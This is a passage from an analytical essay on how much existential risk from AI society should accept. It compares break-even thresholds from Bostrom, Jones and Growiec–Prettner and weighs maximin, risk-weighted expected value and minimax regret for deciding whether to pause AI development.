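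This limit does not apply to gains from longer life. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) reports that with a coefficient of 3, society should accept a one-time risk of at most 2% for faster growth alone, but up to 25% if AI also halved the death rate. An extra television adds little to a rich person's welfare, but extra years at a high standard of living add a lot. Someone at risk from both cancer and AI cares about the total risk of dying, so a cure for cancer can compensate for the danger from AI.

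The lowest thresholds are in *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. They compare a world without transformative AI, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year indefinitely, with one in which AI takes over the economy and growth is much faster, unless the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 45% when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, and it falls to 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2.

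The text of the April 2026 version gives the middle figure as 0.0028%. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper's table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%. Thresholds of around a thousandth of a percent appear only at a coefficient of 2. With a coefficient of 0.7, the welfare from 30% growth is infinite in this model, so any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

At a coefficient of 2, Jones accepts a total risk of 4%, which is very different from the result in *The Economics of p(doom)* at the same coefficient. The starting level of consumption explains most of the gap. The model in *The Economics of p(doom)* sets welfare to zero at the subsistence minimum, and its results fit a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 2, people at that level already have all but 1/47,000 of the maximum possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing.

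The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If the starting level is reduced until a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the threshold rises from 0.001% to about 8% at a coefficient of 2, and from 0.28% to about 16% at 1.5. These thresholds are still cautious compared with Bostrom's 97%, but the most extreme results depend on a value of life far above the one American policymakers use.

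The date of a catastrophe also matters. In another calculation by Growiec and Prettner, AI brings 30% growth but is certain to cause extinction eventually. At a 3% discount rate and a coefficient of 1.5, society should accept such AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With log utility, 42 years would be enough.

Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or company executives will probably make the decision, and that they may be much less risk-averse than the public. Because the thresholds are so sensitive to risk aversion, such a person could sincerely think a gamble is worth taking when most people would refuse it.

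### Paying to reduce the risk

Society could also develop AI while spending more on making it safe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

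For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of his AI scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. According to Klement's *Preventing the terminator scenario*, the optimal spending in one of Jones's scenarios is 29.5% of GDP a year if people also care about their children's and grandchildren's lives.

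Spending on safety research has its own break-even point. An extra 1% of GDP a year for 20 years would cost less than $20,000 per person at today's output. With a life valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points. A high break-even probability for developing AI is not an argument against this spending, because even someone with log utility, who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enough growth, should gladly pay to reduce that chance.

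### Where the spread comes from

The table collects the main results. The 44%, 19% and 0.9% apply the published formulas to the inputs above.

| Model | Who counts | Gain from AI | Alternative | Risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People alive now | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Never | 97% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | People alive now | Same | Never | 44% |
| Bostrom | People alive now | 60 years of life instead of 40 | Never | 33% |
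| Bostrom, risk falls 10% a year | People alive now | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Delay | 19% |
| Binder's condition, risk falls 10% a year | Humanity as a whole | Protection from other causes of extinction | Delay | 0.9% |
| Jones, coefficient of 1 | Present and future people | 10% growth | Never | 33% |
| Jones, coefficient of 2 | Present and future people | 10% growth | Never | 4% |
| Jones, coefficient of 3 | Present and future people | Faster growth and half the death rate | Never | 25% |
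| *The Economics of p(doom)*, coefficient of 1 | Present and future people | 30% growth | Never | 45% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, coefficient of 1.5 | Present and future people | 30% growth | Never | 0.28% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, coefficient of 2 | Present and future people | 30% growth | Never | 0.001% |

Four choices account for most of the differences: how fast extra consumption loses its value, whether AI lengthens life, whose lives count, and whether the alternative is to delay AI or never build it. The first has the largest effect in models where growth is the main benefit. It lowers the threshold from 45% to 0.001% in the last three rows, although the starting level of consumption also contributes. It hardly affects Bostrom's now-or-never results, because the benefit there is extra years of life. He allows for people valuing additional years less as their lives get longer,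 but studies of health decisions suggest that this effect is much weaker than the one economists assume for consumption.

The second choice is whether to assume that AI lengthens life. This assumption explains why Bostrom accepts much more risk than an economist who considers only growth, and why Jones's threshold rises so steeply once he includes medicine. Whether AI would lengthen life is a factual question that people could investigate separately from the ethics. For someone who doubts that superintelligence would defeat ageing, Bostrom's 33% is more relevant than his 97%.

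Counting future people makes little difference in Jones's simple model. They would lose their lives in a catastrophe but enjoy higher consumption if all went well, so including them increases the losses and the gains in the same proportion, and the size of the population cancels out. Whether they count matters much more when the alternative is delay. If the launch of superintelligence were delayed by a few decades, today's elderly could miss everything it might give them, whereas people born after the later, safer launch would still benefit.

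The interests of people alive today also differ. Suppose again that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 10 years left could expect 30 after a successful launch, so launching would raise their life expectancy if the risk of death were below 67%. For a person with 70 years left, the risk would have to be below 22%. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that the poor should too because they have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually make the best launch date earlier.

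Finally, a pause can't be the best choice in a model where the only options are to develop advanced AI now or never. Bostrom's threshold falls from 97% to 19% when people can wait for research that reduces the risk by 10% a year. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) similarly extends Jones's model to allow a pause. Houlden later found an error that had made the code for the pause results miss some of the best solutions. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some settings.

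Most of these thresholds show when building AI would be better than giving it up for ever. They can't serve directly as the break-even point for a pause like the one in the running table, because a pause only delays AI.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of his earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live in the future. Bostrom states this restriction openly, but Häggström regards the statement as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom say he is merely exploring one ethical view, while policymakers may take the results as advice. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

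In online replies to other critics, Bostrom said that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He said it may be part of a more complex ethical position, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

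This objection limits the use of the calculation without showing that it is wrong. The comparison with Binder's condition suggests how much this matters, since the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 1% when the only harm counted from delay is the danger to humanity's survival. Someone who gives substantial weight to both views should expect to favor a longer wait than Bostrom's model recommends.

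Häggström also complains that the model accounts for people's well-being but not most of their preferences. People may care about humanity's future, and few would accept a large chance of everyone's death in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this argument covers only concern for people already alive.

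Häggström also believes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss. Most people would have no say in a launch, whereas a patient considering heart surgery can refuse it. This objection concerns who has the right to take the risk, so even an accurate calculation of everyone's life expectancy would not answer it.

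Other critics point out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under an AI system or the people who control it. In the model, the worst outcome is zero further years of life. If failure instead counted as −1,400 years of good life, the now-or-never condition would be 1,400 × (1 − *x*) − 1,400 × *x* > 40, and the threshold would drop from 97% to 49%.

Critics also object that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom's main comparison assumes that people who forgo superintelligence will have about 40 years left, and he treats other routes to longer life only as a variation on it. He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify waiting longer, and that AI short of superintelligence might help produce such a breakthrough. But he notes that progress has been slow, and that new treatments need years of trials before they can reach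 most of the world.

Suppose such a medical breakthrough cut the death rate by 90% before any launch, so that people could expect 400 years of life instead of 40. With an initial risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the best wait under his formula would be 32 years instead of nine, and people should launch only once the risk had fallen to about 1.7%.

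## Maximin: choosing by the worst outcome

A break-even probability does not help someone who cannot tell whether the true probability is above or below it. Maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed from 1939, needs no probabilities. The chooser finds the worst outcome of each act and takes the act whose worst outcome is least bad.

| | Easy world | Hard world | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
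| Fast development | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 | 60 |

In the running table, maximin recommends a pause whether the probability of a hard world is 90% or one in a million.

Wald drew on game theory, the study of how people choose when the outcome also depends on what others choose. Under his rule, people choose as if an opponent would see their choice and then pick the state that hurts them most. The difficulty of alignment can't respond to a choice in this way, though a rival company can. With only two states, the rule amounts to choosing as if alignment were certain to be hard. In a discussion of nuclear power, the philosopher Jon Elster wrote that under uncertainty people should "act as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen". But he limited this advice to options whose best outcomes are equally good, and here the best outcomes are 100 and 80.

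### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place in it they would occupy, and he argued that they would choose by the worst outcome. He did not recommend this for most decisions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes him as calling maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which have three features:

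- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have results that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were present to the highest degree.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. The maximin choice is B, which seems sensible because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

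Gardiner argued that climate change fits the conditions reasonably well, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He said much the same about genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks this example and Elster's example of nuclear power now look badly out of date, and he treats both as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than his single principle does.

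### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Experts' estimates differ so widely that it is easy to argue that reliable probabilities are lacking. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But he thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually put some limits on a probability. When they can, expected value settles the choice in the running table unless the range includes the 25% break-even point.

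Extinction and permanent loss of control are clearly unacceptable outcomes, but Rawls's argument also requires the cautious option to guarantee something better. The 60 points in the table depend on the pause holding and on researchers using the time. A person with a fatal illness that only advanced AI could cure may also find the result of a pause hard to accept.

The condition about gains is the most doubtful. A pause guarantees 60 points and fast development could bring 100, so the condition holds only if the chooser cares very little about the extra 40. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

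How much those gains matter depends partly on what they are. Someone whose welfare is already near its ceiling, like the average American in Jones's model with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, could reasonably care little about economic growth. It is much harder to justify caring little about the gain Bostrom considers, which is living 1,400 years instead of 40.

Supporters of a pause can reply that it would only postpone the benefits, which makes Rawls's condition about gains more plausible for a two-year pause than for a permanent ban. But this reply also leads to an objection Sunstein discusses, that the argument for maximin becomes trivial when little is lost by being cautious. If a pause lost 1 point in an easy world instead of 20, the break-even probability would be 1/61, or less than 2%. Most people who take a hard world seriously would then choose a pause on expected value alone,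 so maximin adds least when Rawls's condition is easiest to accept.

Rawls's theory may give too little protection against catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that people choosing principles of justice the way Rawls proposed would care greatly about reducing existential risk. Because democracy may not always minimise that risk, these people would have reason to reject the equal political liberty that Rawls expected them to insist on. Many people would see this as a reason not to decide everything by the worst case.

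### Harsanyi's traveller

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the rule would lead to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, so its worst outcome is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore recommends the dull job, however small the chance of a crash, and by the same reasoning it would rule out ever crossing a road.

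The same problem arises in the running table. If the probability of a hard world is 0.1%, fast development has an expected value of 99.9 and a pause has just under 80. Maximin still selects the pause, which lowers expected value by almost 20 points. It would do so even if fast development were worth a million in an easy world. It would also select a pause worth only 1 in a hard world, which would gain one point if alignment is hard and lose 20 if it is easy.

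A defender of Rawls can answer that the rule does not apply to the traveller's choice, because the traveller has a good idea of how rarely planes crash. Sunstein accepts this kind of answer. To economists who object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, he replies that they are assuming the chooser has probabilities to work with. Milton Friedman did assume this, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein points out that we could infer probabilities in the same way from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises, but this would not show that the dogs know the odds.

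This answer works better for a single decision than for a policy that people will revise as they learn. Evidence about alignment is limited, but more will arrive. If next year's research made a hard world a hundred times less likely, maximin would still select the same option unless someone removed the hard world from the decision table.

### Sunstein's four conditions

Sunstein has written about maximin for two decades, and his enthusiasm for it has varied. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, called it an appealing rule whenever people face uncertainty, particularly when the possible outcomes are extremely bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, was much more critical. The published abstract describes the rule as generally "not a good idea" for regulation, and another version has "a terrible idea", because following it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds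 it attractive under four conditions:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them may be worthwhile even in terms of expected value.
3. Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.
4. The probabilities may have "fat tails", which means that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

In most of these cases, expected value may recommend caution anyway. In the running table, a hard world is "not improbable" enough to favor a pause once its probability is above 25%. If the probability were only 1%, a pause would have the higher expected value only if its advantage in a hard world were more than 1,980 points, rather than the table's 60. Fat tails make the worst outcomes more probable, which expected value also takes into account. Knightian uncertainty is the only one of these cases in which maximin can recommend an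 option and expected value cannot.

Even then, *Maximin* advises hesitating if eliminating a danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. Some technologies offer what Sunstein calls "miracles", extraordinarily good outcomes of low or unknown probability, which he regards as a possible mirror image of the worst case. Advanced AI could plausibly produce either kind of outcome.

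In his 2024 paper, Sunstein suggests looking at the sizes of the gains and losses even when their probabilities are unknown. One option might bring 10 at best and −5 at worst, while another brings 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin recommends the first, but whether this is sensible depends on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, the chance of getting 15 may matter more. If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

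He concludes that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are not hugely different, and caution does not cause extremely large losses. The running table fits this description fairly well, since the worst outcomes differ by 60 points and the best by 20. Under Bostrom's assumptions about medicine, the gap in possible gains between building superintelligence and never building it would be far too large for the rule to make sense.

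Sunstein describes this as a crude cost–benefit analysis that needs no probabilities. But in a table with two states, asking whether 60 is more than 20 gives the same answer as assuming that the states are equally likely, which Sunstein himself calls arbitrary. His approach avoids that assumption only to the extent that it leaves the final comparison to judgement, as he says it must in the hardest cases.

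Sunstein also imagines a society facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still very serious hazards, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If the society followed maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophes and might have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur. A government that applied maximin to AI would have to explain why it did not apply the rule to every other technology that might conceivably end civilisation.

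Despite these criticisms, Sunstein ends the paper by favoring caution. He thinks it is reasonable to take strong precautions against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting for more information would be imprudent, even if the precautions turn out to be excessive. He names AI as an example.

### How the list of outcomes changes the answer

Maximin gives a clear answer in the running table partly because each cell summarises many possible outcomes. Fast development in a hard world would probably but not certainly end in catastrophe, and catastrophe could also follow a pause.

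In the earlier worked example, maximin's recommendation depends on whether the table lists averages or final outcomes. There, a pause loses 3 points to delay, adds a 2% risk of its own and cuts the chance of catastrophe in a hard world from 80% to 60%. With averages, fast development scores 20 in a hard world and a pause scores 35, so maximin recommends the pause. With final outcomes, both acts can end in extinction. The worst outcome is 0 for fast development and −3 for a pause, since people lose the benefits during the delay and die anyway. Maximin then recommends fast development, even though the pause would prevent a quarter of the catastrophes expected in a hard world.

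One could reasonably ignore the 3 points and score every extinction as 0. Maximin then produces a tie and doesn't determine a choice. The usual tie-breaker is leximin, which compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst if those are also equal, and so on.

Leximin also has difficulties. Suppose we add to the running table a third state in which some other disaster will destroy civilisation unless advanced AI arrives in time to prevent it.

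| | Easy world | Hard world | Other disaster | From worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0, 60, 80 |

The worst outcomes are equal and the second-worst are 100 for fast development and 60 for a pause, so leximin recommends fast development. Now suppose someone divides the hard world into two, one where alignment is hard because models deceive their developers and one where it is hard because people cannot check the models' work. Each option has the same payoff in both. From worst to best, fast development now has 0, 0, 100 and 100, and a pause has 0, 60, 60 and 80. The second-worst outcomes are now 0 and 60, so leximin recommends a pause, even though the facts have not changed.

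Counting equal payoffs only once would restore the original answer. But if fast development were worth 1 rather than 0 in one of the hard worlds, its second-worst payoff would be 1, and the pause would win again. Expected value avoids this problem because dividing a state also means dividing its probability.

People also disagree about which outcomes to include. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh criticises a model of existential risk from AI for omitting a scenario that deserves to count as an existential threat alongside a widespread loss of human autonomy. Vredenburgh thinks the omission reflects a narrow view in AI safety debates of how such threats arise. Adding an unlikely scenario of this kind might change expected value only slightly, but it could reverse maximin's recommendation.

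### A threshold for plausibility

If maximin counted every imaginable disaster, an opponent of a pause could invent one that only fast development would prevent. Defenders of precaution therefore consider only outcomes that are plausible enough. Gardiner calls for "realistic" outcomes, and the philosopher Henry Shue proposes an "anti-paranoia requirement". Others use the term *de minimis*, from the legal principle that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of people who fear that 5G telephone networks will damage their health. He argues that this fear should not trigger precautions, however grave the imagined harm, because it has no credible scientific basis.

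This seems to conflict with the idea that maximin is for people without probabilities. To call a disaster realistic, someone needs evidence for it, and that evidence gives it at least a rough probability. Hopster accepts this and argues that the rule is for cases in which probabilities are unclear rather than missing. For instance, scientists might put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18%, and have little confidence even in that range.

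The threshold therefore makes maximin depend on probabilities. In the running table, suppose that a hard world counts as realistic only if its probability is at least 1%. Below 1%, maximin ignores the hard world and recommends fast development, as expected value does. Above 25%, both rules recommend a pause. They disagree only between 1% and 25%. Maximin with a threshold is thus a break-even rule with a lower cutoff, chosen without considering the payoffs.

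Critics complain that such a rule is too sensitive to the exact position of the cutoff. Hopster replies that the boundary may be vague, but there are clear cases on either side. He also endorses a principle like Price's, under which a worse catastrophe needs less evidence to justify precautions, provided the evidence passes the minimum threshold. This makes the rule more sensible but also more like expected value, because the cutoff now depends on the stakes.

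The threshold does have a practical advantage, since people may agree more easily that a probability is above 1% than that it is above 25%. If catastrophe can happen only in a hard world, anyone who answered 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, would have to keep the hard world on the list, while Yann LeCun could remove it.

Hopster argues that cost–benefit analysis has a worse problem with uncertain catastrophes. If analysts include them, they cannot give a precise recommendation, and if they leave them out, they ignore what may be the most important outcomes. The first claim is too strong, because analysts can still give a clear recommendation when their range of probabilities excludes the break-even point.

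Another dispute concerns what to do when the evidence is unreliable. If an argument implies a 20% chance that alignment is hard, but people have only 30% confidence in the argument, multiplying the two gives 6%. The philosophers Carter and Peterson object that multiplying makes weaker evidence a reason for less caution, when it should arguably be a reason for more. Hopster defends multiplying as long as the outcome is fixed and is already the worst that could realistically happen.

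His defence leaves out the possibility that alignment could be hard for some other reason even if the argument is wrong. If the chance of that is 10%, the total probability of a hard world is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%, more than double the 6% from multiplication. With a threshold of 10%, a hard world counts as realistic at 13% but not at 6%.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Someone who finds expected value too risky and maximin too cautious can give worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) develops such a rule. It starts with the value of an act's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement over it, weighted by less than the probability of that improvement. A risk-averse person might, for example, use the square of the probability as the weight.

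In the running table, the chance of the better outcome is 1 − *p*, the probability of an easy world. With squared probabilities, fast development is worth 100 × (1 − *p*)² and a pause is worth 60 + 20 × (1 − *p*)². These are equal when (1 − *p*)² is 0.75, so the break-even probability is about 13% instead of 25%. With the tenth power instead of the square, the break-even probability is about 3%. As the power increases, it approaches zero and the rule approaches maximin.

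Under this rule, unlike maximin, the choice still depends on the evidence and on how much value a pause would lose. With squared probabilities, the break-even probability would rise from 13% to about 42% if fast development were worth 200 in an easy world.

Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ in how much extra weight they give to bad outcomes. She argues that when a policy affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, policymakers should assume those people are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. She applies this to climate policy, which affects future generations, and concludes that people today should make large sacrifices to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

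*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes giving bad outcomes extra weight from ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight would do so even if they knew the exact probabilities, whereas ambiguity aversion matters only when they don't. The paper argues that extra weight on bad outcomes is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If that is right, people who favour a pause on precautionary grounds do not have to claim that the probability of alignment being hard is unknowable.

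## Minimax regret: choosing by the largest mistake

Maximin ignores how much a pause would lose in an easy world. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that takes this loss into account. An act's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The chooser takes the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Easy world | Hard world | Largest regret |
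|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pause | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Regret here means a difference between payoffs, not a feeling. In an easy world, a pause has a regret of 20, because its payoff is 80 and fast development would have yielded 100. In a hard world, fast development has a regret of 60. A pause has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the choice under minimax regret.

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, warns against confusing this rule with maximin, because the two agree only in special cases. They agree in the running table, but would not if fast development were worth more than 140 in an easy world. A pause would then have a regret of more than 60 in that world, so minimax regret would recommend fast development, while maximin would still recommend a pause.

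Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe another difference in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, maximin picks whichever does slightly less badly there, even if it is much worse in most other scenarios. This happened in the earlier worked example, where extinction scored −3 after a pause and 0 at full speed. Under minimax regret, that scenario gives pausing a regret of only 3.

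Anderson and Zachary also tried the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case cost, which is maximin applied to costs, led to an average cost of 0.343. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret led to 0.329, close to 0.325, the lowest average that any rule could achieve without knowing the scenario.

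Manski recommends this kind of rule for problems where experts have several credible models and no good way to choose between them. He and two colleagues applied it to climate policy in 2021, treating each of several climate models as possibly correct instead of averaging their forecasts. He adds that when no option dominates, people can call a policy reasonable under some rule, but not optimal.

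### Why the rule amounts to assuming even odds

With two acts and two states, minimax regret gives the same answer as maximizing expected value with a 50% chance of each state. As before, *c* is what caution loses in an easy world and *b* is what it gains in a hard one. Both are positive, since otherwise one act would be at least as good as the other in both states.

The largest regret is *b* for fast development and *c* for a pause, so pausing minimizes the largest regret exactly when *c* < *b*. The break-even probability, *c*/(*b* + *c*), is below 50% under the same condition. Pausing also has a positive expected gain at even odds under this condition, because that gain is (*b* − *c*)/2.

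In the earlier case where a year of safety research produced only a quarter of the knowledge that Gan assumed, the threshold was 54%, so minimax regret would recommend speed. In Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the two states are that a launch would succeed and that it would kill everyone. The threshold is 97%, so the rule recommends launching. With 3% discounting, the threshold is 44% and the rule recommends never launching.

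The equivalence weakens the claim that minimax regret does not need probabilities. Someone with good evidence that the probability of a hard world is only 10% would still have to pause under this rule, even though fast development has the higher expected value at that probability. The rule is more plausible when nobody has such evidence, but even odds are still an assumption.

With more than two states, minimax regret no longer amounts to assuming equal probabilities. If all states are equally likely, dividing the hard world into two states with the same payoffs raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. But the division adds no new regrets, so it can't change what minimax regret recommends. This is an advantage over leximin, which reversed its recommendation after the same division.

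Adding a state with different payoffs can still change which option the rule selects, however improbable that state is. If we add the disaster that only advanced AI can prevent, fast development is worth 100 in that state and a pause is worth 0. The largest regret of a pause then rises to 100, and the rule selects fast development.

The same thing can happen when the table lists final outcomes. In the worked example, a pause had a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. If it does so in a world where fast development would have gone well, people get −3 instead of 100, a regret of 103. If fast development causes a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented, they get 0 instead of 97, a regret of 97. Minimax regret therefore recommends speed because of a 6-point difference that comes entirely from losses from delay, even though the pause is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. As Anderson and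 Zachary observe, planners who use such rules to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities often choose a few scenarios just as arbitrarily.

### Mixing speed and caution

Now suppose that the chooser can put a share *f* on fast development and the rest on a pause, and that the payoffs mix in the same proportions. The regret is 20 × (1 − *f*) in an easy world and 60 × *f* in a hard one. Increasing *f* lowers the first and raises the second, so the largest regret is smallest when they are equal:

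20 × (1 − *f*) = 60 × *f*, which gives *f* = 25%.

The regret is then 15 in both worlds, compared with a largest regret of 20 for a pause alone. In general, the best share for fast development is *c*/(*b* + *c*), the same as the break-even probability, and the largest regret is *bc*/(*b* + *c*). Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, reports that when neither of two options dominates, minimax regret always gives a share to each.

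Mixtures are less useful under the other rules. The expected value of a mixture always lies between those of the two acts, so people who maximise expected value never need one. Under maximin, a pause is better than this mixture, because in a hard world the pause is worth 60 and the mixture only 45.

The figure of 15 is also the value of perfect information at the break-even point, which is how much the expected value would rise if people learned which world they were in before choosing. At that point both acts have an expected value of 75. People who knew which world they were in would develop fast in an easy world and pause in a hard one, for an expected value of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90.

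Under the running table, finding out how hard alignment is can be worth at most 15 points, so it doesn't justify sacrificing more than that. When the probability of a hard world is 10%, speed is probably the right choice anyway, and knowing the answer is worth only 6 points. At 50%, it is worth 10.

### Does splitting make sense for one planet?

Manski's argument for mixtures is most convincing for decisions about many separate cases, such as treating patients. Suppose an established drug cures 50 patients in every 100, and a new one cures somewhere between 30 and 80. Giving everyone the old drug could mean 30 fewer cures per 100 than giving everyone the new one, and giving everyone the new drug could mean 20 fewer than giving everyone the old one. If doctors give the new drug to 60% of patients and the old one to 40%, the shortfall is at most 12.

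Manski compares splitting patients between the two drugs to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Some patients are certain to get the worse drug, but the total loss is limited whichever drug that is. Doctors can also compare the two groups and later switch everyone to the better drug.

Splitting AI companies in the same way would not limit the loss, because companies that race can endanger everyone, while patients who take a bad drug do not endanger those who take the other one. If a quarter of the companies raced in a hard world while the others paused, the racing companies could still cause a catastrophe. The payoff would then be close to 0 instead of the 45 that the formula assumes, and the regret would be close to 60.

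Pacing is a more realistic middle course, but its value need not be an average of the other two, so it belongs in the table as a third act with its own payoffs. If pacing were worth 90 in an easy world and 50 in a hard one, its regret would be 10 in both, lower than the largest regret of the best mixture. If it mostly postponed the danger and was worth 85 and 20, its largest regret would be 40, higher than that of a pause.

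A government could also hold a lottery with a 25% chance of fast development and a 75% chance of a pause. The mathematics is the same as for splitting patients, as Manski notes, but the 15 is an average over possible draws. If the lottery selects fast development and alignment is hard, the loss is the full 60. The government would also have a reason to ignore that draw, because minimax regret ranks a pause above fast development when the government has to choose one of them.

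Some statisticians would penalise such gambles by averaging the square of the regret, which gives large losses more weight. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes this to avoid rules that do well on average but leave a high chance of a serious loss. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) includes a case where the data contain no information about which treatment is better, and the best policy is to treat half the population. Basing the choice on the data can produce the same average regret, but it adds variation between samples for no benefit.

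In the running table, a true 25% split would have a squared regret of 225 in both worlds. The lottery would average 900 in a hard world, far more than the 400 from pausing for certain in an easy one. The best lottery by this measure gives fast development only a 10% chance and lowers the worst-case average to 360. The case for mixing is therefore weak for a decision that affects the whole planet at once.

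### How an unchosen option can change the answer

Suppose someone proposes a third act, an all-out sprint that drops even ordinary safety work to save time. It is worth 150 in an easy world and −40 in a hard one, where the result could be worse than an ordinary catastrophe.

| Regret with the sprint available | Easy world | Hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 50 | 60 | 60 |
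| Pause | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Sprint | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The sprint has the largest regret of the three options, so minimax regret rules it out. But including the sprint raises the best payoff in an easy world from 100 to 150, which raises the regret of a pause there from 20 to 70. The rule's choice therefore switches from a pause to fast development, although the payoffs of those two options have not changed.

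The reversal happens whenever the sprint is worth between 140 and 200 in an easy world. Below 140, minimax regret still recommends a pause, and above 200 it recommends the sprint itself. Maximin recommends a pause in every case.

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection. He thought that under any reasonable rule, the presence of an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

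*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret and is indifferent among three of her four possible actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she has a strict preference between the other two. A fixed ranking of the actions can represent the choices of someone who follows maximin, but not hers.

In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that Chernoff's objection is not a good reason to dismiss the rule. He generally judges rules by the consequences of the choices they produce, and does not think an attractive axiom is enough to recommend one. A defender can add that regret measures how much people lose compared with what was possible. Adding the sprint makes a better result possible in an easy world, so a pause sacrifices more there than it did before.

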